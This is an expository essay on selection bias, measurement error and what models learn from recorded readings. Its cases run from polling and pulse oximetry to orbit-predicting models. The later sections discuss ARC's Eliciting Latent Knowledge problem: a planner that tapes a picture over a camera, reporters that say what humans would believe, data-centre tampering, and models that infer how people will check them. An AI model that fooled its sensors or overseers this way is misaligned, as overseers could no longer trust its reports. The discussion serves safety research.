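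In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its average square is 1/(N−1), which is tiny in a large population. To see how much a larger ρ costs, we can ask how big a random sample would have the same typical error. A random sample of m people has a mean squared error of about σ²/m if m is small compared with the population. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression gives an effective sample size of

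n_eff ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ².

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls combined might have reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Survey data suggested a correlation of roughly −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, meaning his supporters were slightly less likely to respond. At those values, the effective sample size is 404. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would claim a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the margin for a random sample of about 400 people is about 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets can make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

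Doubling f would at least double the effective sample size if ρ stayed the same, but collecting more data by the same process usually raises ρ. In Meng's example, if the pollsters contact twice as many people and response habits don't change, the sample will contain the same proportion of Trump supporters, so the error will stay at about 2.5 points. The correlation ρ rises to about 0.007, and the effective sample size remains 404.

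Size helps when a dataset approaches the whole population. Meng compares an administrative dataset that covers 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% and gets a 60% response rate. The administrative data estimate the average more accurately unless their defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, that threshold falls to about 13 times.

Statisticians already had a measure called effective sample size, which Leslie Kish popularized. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's version accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting. A biased survey can therefore have a large effective sample size by Kish's measure but a very small one by Meng's.

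*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of how many American adults had received a first vaccine dose with the count kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was off by 4.2 points, and its stated margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10.

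Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier draft on behalf of the team that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to track changes and compare places, and a constant bias does little harm to either. They estimated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people for a week in March that Bradley's team had criticized, and 15,000 or more in many other weeks. They also pointed out that people may misreport whether they are vaccinated. In that case, Meng's ρ combines the effects of wrong answers and selection, and nobody can tell from its value which one to fix.

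The survey's bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, but its ranking of the states agreed much better with the CDC's in May than in March. The effective sample size of 10 applies only to one average, so it doesn't show that the other 249,990 responses were worthless.

The pattern has appeared in some other surveys, but not all. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, compared with 14% in one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found a median absolute error of 9.8 percentage points among people aged 18 to 59. Of these surveys, 24 were significantly too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low, which shows that a bias can change direction within months.

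Meng's formula is about averages, but it also bears on prediction. For a given x, p(y | x) is the average of y among the people who have that x, so a flexible model faces the same problem separately for each kind of case. In the admission example, estimating the prevalence of B from the hospital's patients would give 53% instead of 10%. The defect correlation is 0.69 and the effective sample size is about a half, so asking one person chosen at random from the population would give a lower mean squared error.

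### Outcomes that nobody records

The best-known story about selection bias concerns Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the usual version, officers want to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the places with no holes, because planes hit there did not come back.

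Wald's 1943 memoranda, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, contain equations and worked examples, but not that scene. It seems to come from later recollections, including those of the group's director, W. Allen Wallis. The memoranda address the harder problem of estimating how dangerous a hit is when nobody can inspect the lost planes.

In one of Wald's invented examples, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Let q be the probability that a plane survives a hit, and suppose that it is the same for every hit. If 5% of all the planes returned with two hits, then 0.05/q² of them must have been due to take two hits, counting those that went down before or at the second. Wald also assumed that a plane without hits always returns. The shares due to take one or more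 hits must then add up to the 20% of planes that did not come back untouched:

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20.

The solution is q = 0.85, so about 15% of hits bring a plane down. Wald then extended the method to parts of the plane by comparing each part's share of the holes in returning planes with its expected share of all hits. For example, if 25% of hits are expected to strike the engines but only 15% of the holes are there, the probability of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.15/0.25, or 0.51.

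The popular lesson from Wald's work is that the missing planes matter. To learn about them, he needed more than the bullet holes in the planes that returned. He also knew how many planes had left, which corresponds to counting the empty casts in the fishing story, and he had to assume how hits would fall on planes if none of them went down.

In Wald's case outcomes were missing because of enemy fire, but often they are missing because of the decision-maker's own choices. A judge who sets bail has to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, but only defendants who are released can do either. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

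A model that predicts whether defendants will miss court can learn only from the outcomes of those whom judges released. This selection would be fairly harmless if judges relied only on what is in the file, though there would be no labels for any type of defendant whom judges always jail. But judges also see things that the file leaves out. Suppose half the defendants with a certain kind of file have a supportive family, and that 10% of these would miss court, compared with 40% of the others, so that the rate for the whole group is 25%. If judges notice the families in the courtroom and release only those defendants, the model will learn a rate of 10%. A court that trusted the model and released everyone with such a file would see two and a half times as many missed dates as it expected.

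In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to get around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants, using records from New York City. Cases there reach judges more or less by chance, and some judges release more people than others. The team took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare crime under the algorithm and the stricter judge without guessing how any jailed defendant would have behaved. This works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In a broader simulation, the team estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, but that estimate relied on filled-in outcomes for people the judges had jailed.

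Lenders can get the missing labels by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants they would normally refuse. This is expensive, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment.

### What people bother to write down

When people write, they mention what is surprising, important or amusing and leave out what everyone knows, a tendency researchers call *reporting bias*. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words in a very large collection of text and found "murdered" more often than "inhaled" or "exhaled". A system that estimated how often people do things from how often they write about them would rate murder as more common than breathing.

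Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020) tested several language models in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* The models estimated the frequency of common but seldom mentioned actions better than raw text counts did, presumably because they generalize from related text. But they tended to overestimate very rare events. Those models are now old and small, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

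Published papers are a biased sample of scientific experiments because journals prefer experiments that worked. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a language model trained mainly on these papers will acquire a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. The reasoning is plausible, and the paper cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training data improved predictions. That result shows that failures contain useful information, but it doesn't measure how much current models overestimate experimental success.

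Selection can also create associations in text, much as it did between A and B in the hospital. In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) asked two models, BERT and RoBERTa, to fill the gap in sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager". Girls made up about half of all teenagers in 1801 and in 2011, yet both models gave female pronouns a higher probability for more recent dates, with a correlation above 0.75. McMilin's explanation is that fewer women in earlier periods had the resources to become notable, so fewer of them have Wikipedia biographies. Whether a person gets into the data depends on both gender and date, so the two become associated there.

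McMilin supported this with a simulation in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2024). It starts with two independent random quantities and keeps only the cases, about 5%, in which their sum plus some noise is large. This selection makes the two quantities correlated in the remaining cases. The correlation distorted predictions a lot when the input contained no real clue to the answer, but barely at all when it did. The blank-filling sentences contain no such clue, and a sentence that mentioned "her brother's sister" would be less prone to the bias.

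Models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, OpenAI's latest at the time, showed similar associations. Size made relatively little difference, even though the number of parameters varied more than a thousandfold. Later training on instructions and human ratings had more effect. This fits the idea that the bias is in the data and that fitting the data better won't remove it. But selection may not explain all of the bias, because writers used to use "he" for a person of unknown sex, which would also make male pronouns more common in sentences about the past.

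### Tanks and chest X-rays

Teachers often introduce selection bias with a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it works perfectly until somebody tests it on new photographs. The network has learned to recognize the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back decades, which differ on nearly everything, including whose tanks they were, which pictures were sunny and how anyone noticed. None leads back to an original report. The most likely source is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim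 ones. He doesn't seem to have claimed that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, whose team processed their photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness.

The essay argues that such failures are real but less common than the story implies. It cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car-recognition system's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on a different collection of photographs. The drop was large, but the system had still learned something about cars. The essay also lists modern practices that make a system unlikely to learn only brightness, such as randomly lightening and darkening the training images and starting from a network already trained on a million varied photographs.

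Those habits are not always enough. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They started from a network already trained on varied photographs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

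The team found that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, which varied between hospitals. Knowing the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the patients' lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861.

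In the combined dataset, the marker is informative about p(y | x, S=1) because most of the Mount Sinai images came from a sicker group of patients. It has no such meaning in Indiana. Unlike the network in the tank story, this one learned more than the wrong clue, since 0.815 is well above chance. That may make the problem harder to notice. An ordinary test on held-out images from the same two hospitals would have given 0.931 and revealed no problem, a difficulty covered in the later discussion of testing.

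### Corrections and what they assume

The most common remedy is *reweighting*. If one kind of person had a 10% chance of entering the dataset, each such person in it counts ten times. The general weight is 1/P(S=1 | x, c), where S=1 means inclusion in the dataset, x is the model's inputs, and c is other recorded facts that affect selection. This works if selection depends only on x and c, every combination of them had some chance of entry, and the weights are right. When selection depends on x alone, a flexible model with unlimited data doesn't need weights, though they can help a model that is too simple to fit everything.

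The assumption about c is hard to meet. Household Pulse weighted its responses by education, age, sex, race and state, and its estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 points too high. Presumably vaccinated people were more willing to answer than unvaccinated people who matched them on those variables. Meng notes that weighting often reduces the error but will rarely bring ρ down to the level of a random sample. Very unequal weights also make an estimate less stable, because a few people then have a large influence on it.

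Another approach is to estimate the bias from past surveys. ρ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in it has S = 1, but an election result shows how far off the polls before it were. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to a survey of 60,000 Americans before and after the 2024 election. Although the survey's designers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, the correlation for Trump voters before further weighting was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The effective sample size in each state was between 12 and 22, from as many as 4,222 responses. That calculation compares all respondents with actual voters, which adds some error, but limiting it to confirmed voters reduced the typical error only from 13 points to 12.

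Chooi then used the 2016 correlation and 2016 turnout figures to correct the 2024 estimates. The typical error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5. The method assumes that people's reluctance to respond stays about the same from one election to the next. It did in this case, as Chooi acknowledges, but the German vaccination surveys show that a bias can reverse in less than a year.

James Heckman's correction, from *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), tries to model the selection itself. The standard example is wages, which we observe only for people who work. Suppose the wage a person could earn is βx plus an unobserved influence u, and that the person works if γz plus another unobserved influence v is above zero. If u and v are correlated, workers are not a fair sample even among people with the same x. Heckman showed that their expected wage is

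βx + rσ × φ(γz)/Φ(γz),

where r is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve and the area beneath it up to that point. The researcher estimates γ from data on who works, computes the fraction for each worker and includes it as an extra variable when estimating wages.

The formula requires u and v to be jointly normal, and the researcher needs x and z for both people who work and people who don't. In practice, z should also include something that affects whether people work but not what they could earn. Researchers have often used the number of young children, which is debatable because time away from work may lower a parent's pay. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the exact shape of the normal distribution. In bail data, which judge a defendant happens to get is a better candidate, because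 it affects release but probably not how the defendant would behave once free.

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl asked more generally when any method could recover p(y | x) from selected data. They start from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the causes of S. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (2014), they and Jin Tian proved that the selected data alone are enough to recover p(y | x) only if the diagram implies that S is independent of y once x is known. McMilin points out that the pronoun task does not meet this condition, so analyzing the same text could not give the right answer without more assumptions or outside data.

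Outside data can rescue some cases. Suppose S is independent of y given x and c together, and that a census or similar source gives p(c | x) for the whole population. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c, S=1) p(c | x), summed over all values of c.

In a hypothetical survey of one age group, 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates are vaccinated. If 80% of the respondents are graduates, the survey's overall vaccination rate is 66%. If the census shows that only 40% of the age group are graduates, the corrected rate is 58%. This correction assumes that vaccinated people were no more likely to respond than unvaccinated people with the same level of education, and the survey data alone can't show whether that is true.

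Bareinboim and Pearl also study cases where selected data still give part of the answer. Medical researchers often recruit people because they have a disease and then add a comparison group without it, so selection depends only on y. By the earlier formula for odds, this multiplies the odds by the same number for every x. The data therefore give the wrong risk for smokers and for non-smokers but the right ratio between their odds. Researchers can then calculate the correct risks if they know the overall rate of the disease from another source.

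Reweighting can't correct the bias in the admission example, because people with neither condition had no chance of entering the hospital and the sample contains none of them to weight. Someone who knows the admission rule and the size of the town can still calculate the true risk. Of every 100 people in the town, 81 are outside the hospital, and all of them have neither condition. Adding them to the 9 who have B without A gives 90 people without A, so their risk of B is 9 in 90, or 10%.

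## Sensors and the state behind the reading

A dataset can include every relevant case and still mislead, because each entry records a reading, not the condition that caused it. In a broad sense, a *sensor* is any device or channel whose output depends on a hidden state and is recorded as data. This includes a thermometer and a nurse who writes notes. A model is trained to predict readings. Whether it also learns the state behind them depends on how much the state helps with the predictions and whether the readings could reveal it.

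### A fault that the model inherits

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light in a different proportion from oxygen-poor blood, and the device converts that proportion into a percentage. Manufacturers work out the conversion on volunteers, whose oxygen they also measure directly in samples of arterial blood. This gives them an independent reference, which the first makers of thermometers lacked, but the conversion may not suit people who differ from the volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many oximeters read too high on dark skin.

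*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings at a Michigan hospital with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, which would not usually alarm a doctor, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases among Black patients and 3.6% among White patients. In a larger set of records from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

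Suppose a developer trains a model on hospital records to predict the next oximeter reading. If a patient's true oxygen level is 88% and the oximeter reads five points too high, the best prediction is 93%. Neither more records of the same kind nor an ordinary test would reveal the error. The same was true of the cost label in Obermeyer's study, but there the error came from the choice of label rather than from the instrument.

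The model might still represent the shortage of oxygen internally, as in the earlier case of the woman with a fever, because the shortage helps it predict other entries, such as faster breathing. But it would continue to predict 93%.

A developer who has arterial measurements could use those as the label instead. If the inputs included skin tone, or something correlated with it, the model could learn the correction. But doctors take arterial samples mostly from very sick patients, so the selection problem returns. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from at least ten people in its earlier guidance. Better devices won't correct the readings already in hospital archives.

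### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) presents a thought experiment about the same gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

An automated system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But someone could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good. A passage from the report on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page describes a graver case, in which tampered cameras show happy people regardless of what is happening.

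An obvious response is to ask the model. Developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The argument that this may fail has five premises:

1. People supply the right answers for training by looking at what the camera shows.
2. Nobody has fooled the camera in the training cases, so these answers are true.
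3. Training favours a reporter only for matching the answers.
4. At least two reporters match all of them. One reports where the diamond is, and the other works out what the camera shows and what a person would conclude from it.
5. The two reporters disagree once somebody fools the camera.

It follows that a perfect score in training doesn't tell the developers which reporter they have.

| What happened | Camera shows | Answer from the diamond's location | Answer from the camera's view |
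|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond left alone | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond taken in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| Diamond taken, picture left | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like those in the top two rows. Dropping the second premise makes the problem worse. If a thief had fooled the camera in some training cases, people would have labelled those cases "yes", and the reporter that gave the diamond's true location would have had the higher loss.

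The argument shows that training might produce the wrong reporter, but not how likely that is. Both reporters fit the training data, so the outcome depends on inductive bias. Looking up the diamond's location may be the simpler computation, since the predictor has presumably already computed it. But the predictor is trained only to predict the picture, and a reporter could use that prediction directly.

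The fourth premise also assumes that the predictor represents the diamond's location. That is plausible if the location affects later frames, because the picture might fall over. But Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes how the assumption could fail, using a test for prime numbers as an analogy. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, you pick a smaller number a and check whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Prime numbers always pass. Almost all other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, such as 561, pass for every choice. A program with only this test would treat 561 exactly as it treats a prime and would not record the difference. If a predictor recognized undisturbed diamonds in a comparable way, it would have no record of the theft for a reporter to look up.

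Mathematicians do have quick tests that identify 561 as composite, and the post has no clear example of two different mechanisms that produce the same output and that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, it gives only about a 20% chance that a general theorem guarantees people can always tell such mechanisms apart and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Training data as a camera

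Hubinger and colleagues compare data collection to a camera, a comparison they took from the vault story. They think a good predictor must model both the world and the camera, and the vault shows why most clearly. Information about which way the camera points and whether anything is about to cover the lens helps predict the next frame. So does information about things outside the frame. For example, the wall that holds the camera never appears in the video, but the video will change if the wall collapses.

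Text works the same way. The news articles in a training set depend on the day's events, on what editors think readers want, and on which pages a developer's program copies and keeps. A model that represented only the events would predict far too many articles about routine ones, such as people catching the bus, while a model that represented only the editors' habits would predict style well but content badly.

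It is less clear how much of the world such a model needs to represent. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to represent the writer's surroundings in some detail and distant matters more coarsely, because each additional detail about distant things improves the predictions less. They argue that a capable language model would have to represent more than the individual writer, since what people write depends so much on their circumstances. Their argument is about what would lower the loss for a very capable model, and a smaller one might need much less.

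The camera account has a consequence for anyone who uses such a model. To prompt a language model is to supply some text and ask what would come next. In terms of probability, the prompt is an observation, and a good predictor weighs each possible state of the world by

p(state | text) ∝ p(text | state) × p(state).

Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on what a sensor shows an *observation conditional*. A user can condition a model on a camera showing a diamond but not on the diamond being there. Suppose someone wants a model to write as if a central bank had cut interest rates to zero, and starts the prompt with a headline about the cut. The model's prediction should cover every situation in which that headline might enter the data, including satire and economics exercises. Adding "New York Times" to the prompt makes satire less likely, but anyone can type those words. Even a web address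 recorded with the text is an observation that somebody could have faked or mislabelled.

The state a model infers also depends on what else it represents. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text in which Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. If it had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake.

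The difference between a state and an observation of it often hardly matters. If thieves take the diamond in 1% of cases and leave a picture of it in a fifth of those, then when the camera shows a diamond, the chance that the real one is gone is about 0.2%. But this figure holds only for cases that arise as they did in training. Suppose a planner can either post guards, which keeps a diamond on camera with probability 0.99, or tape a picture to the lens, which does so with probability 0.999. If it picks the plan more likely to show a diamond, it will choose the tape, and the camera will no longer indicate whether the diamond is there.

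### From text to the world

A common argument that language models learn about the world treats modelling as transitive. The argument is that text models the world, because what people write depends on what is there, and that a language model models text and therefore models the world. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym janus, makes a related claim. It compares a trained language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. It also argues that a model would get the best possible training score by following the actual rule that governed how the data developed from one moment to the next.

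The claim that text carries information about the world is safe enough, even though some text is fiction and some is wrong. The step from the two premises to the conclusion is weaker, because relations of this kind are not always transitive. For instance, two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third and −0.28 with each other.

That extreme can't occur if the model's only contact with the world is through text. In the simplest case, where all the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the correlations multiply, so if world and text correlate at 0.6, and text and model do too, world and model correlate at 0.36. The data processing inequality, a more general result from information theory, implies that the model can't contain more information about the world than the text does, though it can contain less. For example, if weather reports vary with both the weather and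 the writer's style, a model that captured only the style would predict the reports better than chance but contain no information about the weather.

As a model gets closer to perfect prediction, it has to capture everything that affects the text, including the weather. The transitive step is then sound, but only for differences in the world that leave some trace in the text. If two states lead to the same text, training doesn't reward a model for telling them apart. We can therefore conclude only that a very good model of text also models the parts of the world that affect what people write and what developers collect. Those parts include a great deal, but not whether the diamond is really there when the picture would look the same without it.

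Even a very accurate predictor can treat different states as the same. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of the board game Othello often paired the wrong board position with the right set of legal next moves, which was all the training task required.

### Orbits and forces

The main experiment in that paper tests whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

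They then trained it a little more, this time to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already worked with masses and distances ought to learn this from a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its answers for the rest were poor. In a larger test on simulated systems, they summarized its forces using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the forces came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

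One could object that the positions never contained enough information. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the planet's own mass, but a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The planet's mass is therefore barely *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would hardly determine it. The team addressed much of this objection by rescaling the forces along each orbit in the test on our solar system, which removes the mass, and by supplying two known forces for every orbit in the larger test. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does depend on both masses. That model produced a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance, which is wrong but does fall with distance.

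Records can also fail to identify the law itself. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to it. In units where both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, a planet started there at the right speed for a circular orbit moves in exactly the same way forever under either law, so even a perfect recording of unlimited length would fit both equally well. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives the same example and notes that the match is approximate for orbits that are nearly circular, as many real ones are.

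Releasing the planet from rest at distance 2 does distinguish the two laws. Gravity initially accelerates it inwards at 1/4 and the spring at 2, so after 0.4 units of time the planet's distance under the two laws differs by about 0.138. If the measurement has a typical error of 0.1, someone who guesses the law from one release will be wrong about 25% of the time. Ten releases reduce this to about 1.5%, but repeating the circular orbit ten times would not help distinguish the laws.

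This can't be what went wrong for Vafa and colleagues, because their simulated orbits had many shapes and sizes. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the encoding instead. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the trained model's internal codes for the bins, with an R² of about 0.86. A model that represents positions badly will have trouble with the distances that gravity depends on.

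Liu and colleagues trained new models on simulated orbits, using plain numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to the inputs to make the models more robust. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the model's internal state almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. With two positions the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. The reason is probably that, over a short time step Δt,

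next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve. Models given more positions predicted better, so anyone choosing by prediction error would have rejected the models that represented the force.

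Every sun in Liu's data had the same strength, but the suns in Vafa's data ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. The short history would not have been enough there, because two positions can't reveal the mass of an unfamiliar sun. Reading a quantity from a model's internal state also shows only that the information is present. Vafa and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether the model uses that information when it learns a new task.

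A model that fails to find Newton's law can still represent more than a list of readings. An ellipse is a true description of an orbit, and Kepler worked with ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The model's description of the world suits the task it was trained on, but may be of little use for other tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with ten known forces per system, and asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models are now more than a year old, and the test was too small to support much of a conclusion about language models in general.

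### Two models of one temperature

Researchers increasingly use trained models as instruments, with the output standing in for a measurement. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that such a model needs a property that ordinary tests don't check. She calls it *measurement stability*. Take all the models that a given training process might reasonably have produced, for example with different training runs, data samples or sensors. The measurement is stable if any two of them, m₁ and m₂, give equivalent results for the same observation o in every context c where the quantity itself has kept its meaning:

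m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c).

This extends Regnault's test of thermometers to models, and it has the same limitation.

In her demonstration, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer temperature from a public dataset of hourly air-quality sensor readings. Both models received absolute and relative humidity. Model A also received signals from two gas sensors, aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B received signals from two other gas sensors. She trained both models on the first 60% of the data, skipped the next 20% so that conditions had time to change, and tested them on the last 20%.

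The two models had similar average errors in both periods and were about equally well calibrated, meaning that the true temperature fell inside their stated ranges about as often as it should. Adding noise to the inputs harmed them to a similar degree. But Žliobaitė found that the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature. She concludes that the process doesn't yield a well-defined measurement, and that the disagreement doesn't justify calling one model valid and the other invalid.

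There is a more ordinary explanation to consider first. Predictions from a regression are less spread out than the true values, an effect known as shrinkage. A model with imperfect inputs will on average guess too low for hot hours and too high for cold ones, so its errors will vary with the true temperature even if nothing unusual is going on. For ordinary linear regression we can calculate the size of the effect. If you plot the predictions for the training data against the true values, the slope of the best-fitting line equals R². The slope of the difference between two models is therefore

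R²(A) − R²(B).

On the training data, shrinkage alone can explain a straight-line trend in the difference between the two models' predictions only to the extent that one model fits better than the other. If they fit equally well, the two shrinkages cancel. If their R² values were 0.90 and 0.85, their predictions would differ by an average of half a degree at ten degrees above the mean temperature.

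Žliobaitė plotted the test period, and the formula doesn't carry over to it. Once the relations between the sensors have changed, two models can have the same average error but different slopes. She doesn't report the slopes, so shrinkage could account for part of the pattern. Rescaling each model's output to a slope of 1 could show how much disagreement is left. This also matters for her definition, which treats results as equivalent if they differ only by a permitted change of scale. A straight-line disagreement is like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and recalibration would remove most of it.

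Another possible explanation involves the humidity inputs, which both models share. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air divided by the most that air can hold at that temperature. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity therefore gives this maximum, and a known curve relates the maximum to temperature. The two humidity inputs are almost enough to determine the temperature, but a linear model can't divide one input by another or follow a curve. Each model probably uses its gas sensors to correct the resulting error, and different sensors correct it differently. If so, the disagreement comes largely from the restriction to linear models, and a more flexible pair with the same sensors might agree closely.

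Accuracy also limits how far two models can disagree. If each has a typical (root-mean-square) error of one degree on some set of cases, their typical disagreement there can't exceed two degrees. Žliobaitė describes stability as independent of the usual tests, but that is too strong for cases like the tested ones. Her claim holds up better for untested conditions and for quantities with no reference value, such as a patient's pain, where agreement between models may be one of the few available checks.

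### More sensors and better labels

Installing more sensors helps against a thief who has to fool each one separately, but not against an attack that defeats them all at once. Suppose a thief can fool any one sensor with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of fooling four is then 0.0001. If there is also a 1% chance of an attack that defeats every sensor at once, perhaps by altering the files where the system stores their readings, the overall chance is about 0.0101, and adding a hundred more sensors would barely reduce it. ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms raises this worry about redundant sensors. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, then whoever controls the data centre can change the readings from every sensor.

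Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another of the same kind. A second oximeter of the same design will repeat the first one's error on dark skin, whereas a blood test won't. Yuan and Liu prove a general version of this for physical laws. Under some technical conditions, a learner can recover the true law to any desired accuracy exactly when, for every pair of different candidate laws, some permitted experiment would give different results. They also show that not knowing how a sensor works can make it impossible to identify the law. For example, a sun with eight times the gravitational strength and orbits twice as wide produces the same orbital periods. A sensor half as sensitive to distance would make this system look identical to the original, so a learner that doesn't know the sensor's sensitivity can't tell them apart. Using the sensor to measure something of known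 size would resolve the ambiguity.

Another proposal is to train the predictor on one set of sensors and hold back a second set. People would see the second set's readings before labeling the cases, so that they notice thefts that the first set missed. The Alignment Research Center objected in a post that the reporter could learn to predict the hidden readings as well and work out what a person would conclude from all of them. A commenter replied that this is unlikely if the developers install the new sensors after collecting the training data and keep any mention of them out of it. This reply is reasonable, but it becomes weaker as models get better at inferring how people are likely to check on them.

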